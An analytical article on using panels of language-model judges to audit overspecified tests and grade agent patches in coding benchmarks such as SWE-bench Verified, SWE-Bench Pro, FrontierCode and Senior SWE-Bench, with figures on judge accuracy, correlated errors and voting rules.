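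For a company choosing an agent, the 42% is probably the most useful of the three scores. It still penalizes an agent for not reading the code carefully, but not for guessing wrong about something the agent couldn't have known.

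## Can several judges separate bad patches from unfair tasks?

OpenAI had five engineers review each suspect task in SWE-Bench Pro, but this kind of review is slow and expensive. A cheaper option is to have several language models judge the tasks, then combine their verdicts by a fixed rule.

Judges can audit a task by asking whether its tests would reject some correct patches, or grade a patch by asking whether it's correct. A judge that does one of these well won't necessarily do the other well. For example, if an agent names its late-fee function `add_late_fee` and the hidden test calls `apply_late_fee`, an auditor should object to the test and a grader should accept the patch.

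### Auditing tests with two models

Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol look for overspecified tests. Each model had to imagine competent developers who work in the repository and have read the specification, but haven't seen the tests or the original fix. It then rated, from 1 to 4, whether every correct fix these developers might write would pass the evaluation tests. The examples below apply the scale to the late-fee task.

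| Score | What the tests check | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | What the specification describes | An overdue invoice for $100.00 gets a fee of $1.50 |
| 2 | Something a careful reader would infer | An invoice that isn't due yet gets no fee |
| 3 | One valid result where several are possible | A fee of 124.5 cents becomes 125 |
| 4 | How the engineer wrote the fix | The function's name is `apply_late_fee` |

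Two models score each task. Before scoring, each model lists everything the tests require, marks what the specification or an existing convention settles, and, for each remaining requirement, describes a reasonable fix that would break it. The final score is the lower of the two scores, so the pair flags a task only when both models give it a 3 or a 4.

Aggarwal and Hu collected 344 tasks with known answers to measure the two judges' accuracy. Earlier human audits had found 187 of them overspecified. The other 157 were considered sound because three annotators had approved them and at least 90% of the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified had resolved them, with patches that differed from one another. Aggarwal and Hu developed the prompt on 138 of the 344 tasks, then ran it once on the remaining 206. The judges flagged 100 of the 112 overspecified tasks (89%) and 4 of the 94 sound ones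 (4%).

These were clear cases, so the pair is probably less accurate on borderline tasks. It also found fewer of the known faults in SWE-Bench Pro (78%) than in the original SWE-bench (97%).

### How many tasks did the judges flag?

The pair flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). The Pro figure is close to OpenAI's estimate of 30%, although OpenAI also counted other faults, such as weak tests. The judges' false-flag rate on Pro is unknown because there were no known sound tasks from Pro to test them on. Correcting for the measured error rates hardly changes the 23% for Verified. If the false-flag rate were 10%, the top of its confidence interval, the corrected share would be about 17%.

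On average, the top 30 submissions resolved 31% of the flagged tasks in Verified and 88% of the others. The judges flagged hard tasks more often, but this doesn't explain the whole gap. Among tasks that annotators expected to take less than 15 minutes, the submissions resolved 41% of the flagged ones and 93% of the rest. The judges may still have noticed something else that made the flagged tasks difficult.

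Aggarwal and Hu checked this by loosening the tests and regrading old patches. They collected 2,186 patches, from 108 flagged tasks, that had failed only the evaluation tests. Claude Opus 5.5 then edited those tests to remove requirements the specification left open. Each edited set still had to reject the unfixed code and accept the reference solution and every patch that had passed before. Claude produced acceptable edits for 93 tasks and declined to change the other 15. With the loosened tests, 1,331 of the patches (61%) passed.

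In one of these tasks, django-11790, agents had to make the username box on a login form include its maximum length in the web page again. The original test required the program to store the length as the number 255. Many agents stored it as the text "255", which produces the same web page. When the test checked the page instead, 22 of the 23 patches that had failed the original test passed.

### Did the loosened tests accept wrong patches?

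A looser test will usually pass more patches, including some wrong ones. The task pylint-4661 shows how this can happen. The issue is a request for Pylint to follow a standard that puts a program's data in `~/.local/share`, but the hidden test requires a different folder, meant for temporary cache files. None of the top 30 submissions passed the hidden test. All 30 passed a loosened version, and at least some of them used the folder named in the issue. But the loosened test would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports.

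Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of the 417 patches that had failed, 120 (29%) then passed, and 96 of those came from just five tasks. In four of the five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them.

If 29% of wrong patches also passed on the flagged tasks, about 45% of the 2,186 patches were correct, instead of 61%. This estimate is rough because wrong patches may be easier or harder to catch on the flagged tasks than on the others.

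In another version of the experiment, Claude didn't see the judges' explanations and was allowed to leave the tests unchanged. It did so for all 79 unflagged tasks, but on the flagged tasks it loosened the tests enough for 49% of the patches to pass. Claude was also one of the judges and may have been repeating its own verdicts, which makes the result less reassuring.

If all the newly passing patches were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. The stricter SWE-ABS tests lowered leading agents' scores on the same benchmark by 14.6 points on average. False rejections and false acceptances may therefore be about equally common on this benchmark, and could largely cancel out in the total score.

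### What did the second judge add?

Aggarwal and Hu also report how each judge performed on its own on the 206 test tasks. The last row of the table follows from the others. The pair flagged the same number of tasks as Claude, so GPT must have flagged every task that Claude flagged.

| Who has to flag the task | Overspecified tasks flagged (of 112) | Sound tasks flagged (of 94) |
| --- | --- | --- |
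| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 105 | 17 |
| Both | 100 | 4 |
| Either | 105 | 17 |

Aggarwal and Hu write that requiring the judges to agree removes most false flags. That's true compared with using GPT alone, but adding GPT to Claude brings no improvement over Claude alone. Using both still gave some protection against choosing the weaker judge, since nobody knew in advance which model would do better.

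The two judges' errors were correlated. GPT also flagged all four of the sound tasks that Claude wrongly flagged. If their errors had been independent, both would have wrongly flagged only about 0.8% of the sound tasks (4% of 18%), which is less than one task.

Some of these may not be mistakes. The tests in the four tasks require details that the specifications leave open, such as an exact error message or the order of a list. Nearly every top agent happened to choose the details the tests required, which is partly why Aggarwal and Hu had counted the tasks as sound.

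### How many independent opinions is a panel worth?

The formula for the value of repeated runs on Real-SWE also works for judges. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Unless ρ is 0, the panel can never be worth more than 1/ρ judges, however many models somebody adds.

On the 206 test tasks, Claude made 16 errors and GPT made 24, with 11 in common. Their errors therefore had a correlation of about 0.5, so the two judges provided about as much information as 1.3 independent ones.

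Larger panels have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that chose the better of two answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had models decide how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check product labels for online shopping.

| Study | Panel | Average correlation | Worth in independent judges |
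| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open-weight models with 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

None of these panels audited coding tasks, but the pattern is consistent enough that I wouldn't expect a coding panel to be an exception.

 

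Unanimous agreement is also limited evidence, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one. When they all agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on two others.

Choosing models from different companies may not help much. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. Adding five weaker open-weight models to six leading ones helped. On one dataset, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%.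 However, GPT, Claude and Grok alone were right 93.3% of the time.

### How well do models grade patches?

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 Django patches written by agents. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but 55 were wrong according to the SWE-ABS tests and a later check of the labels. The reviewers could read the repository and run code, but couldn't see the hidden tests or the official fix.

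At its highest setting in the study, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected only 2 of the 35 correct patches but accepted 25 of the 55 wrong ones (45%). The two smaller models accepted slightly more wrong patches. Asking Opus again didn't help either, since none of its 20 repeated reviews changed the verdict.

The 45% figure may make the reviewers look worse than they are. Another run of Claude Opus 5.5 judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue didn't require the behaviour that the failing test checked. The reviewers accepted wrong patches least often when the issue clearly required that behaviour. So some of their apparent mistakes may be correct verdicts on patches that failed unfair tests, although no person has checked this.

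The same difficulty affects *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), a study of patches from 35 agents. Three judges saw only the issue and the patch. For a typical agent, two of them accepted about 66% of the patches that had failed the hidden tests, and the third, GPT-6 Sol, accepted 40%. On the same tasks, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half.

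Stronger agents may make more convincing mistakes, but their failed patches are also more likely to be correct work that an overspecified test rejected. Li's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because it treats the test results as correct.

### Do models agree with people?

People don't agree well about whether a patch is valid unless they share a standard. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied this on Google's internal code. Three raters each wrote their own list of what a valid fix must do, then judged 52 patches that had already made the failing test pass. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three new raters who shared carefully written lists, or rubrics, reached 0.66.

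Shi and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade 115 patches with rubrics that a model had drafted and developers had corrected. The developers had to change 44 of the 50 drafts. Gemini's agreement with the human verdicts was 0.75 on the patches where three raters had independently agreed, and 0.57 on all the patches. About 35% of all the patches Gemini accepted were invalid according to the human raters.

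A shared rubric can make raters agree without making their verdicts fair. One of the paper's sample rubrics requires the fix to be in a particular file and use a particular C++ feature. Raters who follow it will all reject a patch that fixes the bug another way, just as an overspecified test would.

Comparing a model with the majority of a human panel can also make the model look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) points out that on disputed items, a model can match the majority better than individual people match each other. A fairer comparison leaves out one person at a time and measures how well that person agrees with the rest.

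### Which mistakes does each voting rule favour?

Suppose three judges each accept 45% of wrong patches and reject 6% of correct ones, roughly like Claude Opus 5.5 in Shen and colleagues' study. If their errors were independent, the voting rule would make a large difference:

| A patch passes if | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three judges accept it | 9% | 17% |
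| At least two accept it | 43% | 1% |
| At least one accepts it | 83% | Less than 0.1% |

If the judges always made the same mistakes, every row would be 45% and 6%. Real panels fall somewhere between that case and the table's figures, so requiring unanimity will catch fewer wrong patches than the table shows.

*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) argues for unanimity when a team decides whether to use AI-written code, because accepting a bad patch does more harm than sending a good one to a person for review. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) supports letting a minority of judges veto. Its models judged feedback on students' programs, and recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid. A veto worked better than a majority vote, but it couldn't fully correct for the judges' tendency to accept invalid feedback.

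A benchmark's makers have different priorities from a team merging code. Requiring unanimous acceptance would raise the failure rate by rejecting more correct work, and readers might blame the agents. For audits, the best rule depends on what happens to flagged tasks. If the makers delete them, requiring both judges to flag a task helps keep sound tasks in the benchmark. If engineers will review them, letting either judge flag a task makes more sense. In Aggarwal and Hu's test, that would have found five more faulty tasks, but engineers would have had to review 13 more sound ones.

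More complicated voting rules don't seem to help much. Hossain and colleagues tried rules that give less weight to judges that make the same errors, and none beat a simple majority in the factuality and code settings they screened. They recommend choosing the rule by testing on a small set of examples with trusted answers.

An additional model can also settle disagreements by re-examining the evidence. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), three model judges labelled 249 coding attempts and fully agreed on 104. A fourth model decided the rest, with instructions not to count votes. This stops two judges with weak arguments from outvoting one with a strong argument, but it can't catch mistakes that all three judges share.

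### FrontierCode's mix of graders

Judges don't have to replace tests. In FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues use tests and other automatic checks where they can, and models for the things that are hard to test:

| What they check | How they check it |
| --- | --- |
| The patch does its job | Hidden tests |
| It doesn't break the build or the project's formatting rules | Commands that must finish without an error |
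| The agent's own tests are useful | They must fail on the old code |
| The patch changes only what it should | Limits on files and lines, sometimes with a model's review |
| The code is well written | A model applies the maintainer's written criteria |

For tasks with many valid solutions, a model can also adapt the hidden tests to the patch before the tests run. In the late-fee task, it could change the test to call `add_late_fee` while still checking for 125 cents. That would fix the name mismatch but not the missing rounding rule. The model can edit the program instead of the test, so somebody has to check that it doesn't repair the agent's bugs.

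The project's maintainers decide which criteria are blockers, and a patch that fails any blocker scores zero. This works like requiring a unanimous vote, so each extra blocker is another chance to reject good work. If a task had ten blockers that each wrongly rejected 1% of good patches, independently, together they would reject almost 10%.

To find such errors, each task's author writes a deliberately bad solution designed to pass and a valid alternative that should pass. Cognition's researchers also solve a random subset of the tasks themselves to check that the instructions are clear. This is close to a human baseline, but the announcement doesn't report the results.

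The announcement says that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro. Elsewhere it describes the same 81% as a reduction in all grading errors compared with other leading benchmarks. These are different claims, and outsiders can't check either one because the tasks are private.

### Tests written after the patch

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 tasks from open-source projects, half of them private. Its instructions are short and leave many design choices to the agent. In one task, the agent must enable Harbor, a testing tool, to run a job in several steps. The original engineer had Harbor look for a folder named `steps`, but `phases` would have worked as well, so a test written in advance could easily reject a good solution.

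For tasks like this, a validation agent writes the tests after seeing the patch:

1. An expert writes a recipe that describes what to test, such as whether the steps run in order, without fixing the names.
2. The validation agent reads the recipe and the patch, then writes test scripts that use the patch's own names and formats.
3. A model reviews the scripts, and the validation agent revises them if something is missing.
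4. The finished scripts run like ordinary tests, with no model involved in the result.

The tests may cover only three kinds of requirement: behaviour that the instruction asks for, established practices in the code that affect how it works, and general good practice with no reasonable alternative, such as not returning 20 million items in a single response. Real-SWE has a similar rule that requirements must be stated or reasonably discoverable.

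Snorkel AI runs the validation agent three times on the reference solution and three times on an empty patch. It keeps the task only if the reference passes every time and the empty patch never does. Three runs can't rule out an unreliable grader, because one that wrongly rejected the reference 20% of the time would still accept it in all three runs about half the time. Unusual correct patches and nearly correct wrong ones are harder to grade than the reference or an empty patch. Snorkel AI also tests several reference solutions, which should help with the unusual correct patches.

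Two more models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score the quality of the code. Snorkel AI averages their scores, and the average has to be above 2 out of 5. A high enough score from one judge can therefore offset a low score from the other. For example, scores of 4 and 1 would pass, but 3 and 1 would not.

These quality checks change the results a lot. Claude Opus 5.5, the current leader, passes 61.8% of the time on correctness alone and 39.3% with the checks included. The checks can also change the ranking. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports that in July GPT-5.5 led on correctness with 56.8%, ten points ahead of Claude Fable 5, but Fable 5 led by 13 points with the quality checks.

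### What judges need to see when the code is private

Aggarwal and Hu's judges saw only the specification and the tests. That's enough to find requirements that the specification doesn't state, but not to decide whether an agent could have discovered them. On private code, auditors also need the repository and any other tools the agent had, such as the company's messages. They can probably do without the reference solution. Showing it to Aggarwal and Hu's judges changed 5 of 138 flags, while running the same prompt again changed 6.

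Judges who grade patches need the specification, the repository and a way to run the code. They shouldn't know whether the patch passed the hidden tests, because that would make it harder for them to reach an independent verdict. For a patch that failed, the maker can then compare the two kinds of judgement:

| | Auditors think the tests are fair | Auditors think the tests are unfair |
| --- | --- | --- |
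| Graders reject the patch | Probably the agent's failure | Repair the task and grade the patch again |
| Graders accept the patch | An engineer should look at it | Probably a false rejection |

Using different models to audit the specification and grade the patches would make the comparison somewhat more informative, since a model may misread the specification the same way in both roles. But no panel of judges can recover an unwritten rule that only the finance department knows. The judges may recognise that the specification doesn't specify how to round, but someone at the company has to say which answer is right.

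Each commercial model on the panel also requires sending the private code to another company. If open-weight models prove accurate enough, the benchmark's maker could run those on its own computers instead.

Whichever models it uses as judges, the maker should have engineers label a sample of the current agents' patches and publish how often each judge was wrong and how often the judges were wrong on the same patch. Labels for older agents' patches aren't a safe substitute. When Li corrected the score of an agent's new version with the judges' error rates on the previous version, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

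Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so engineers could audit all of them themselves. Model judges would be more useful for sorting its more than 450 failed attempts, which would let the engineers focus on the patches where the judges and the tests disagree.
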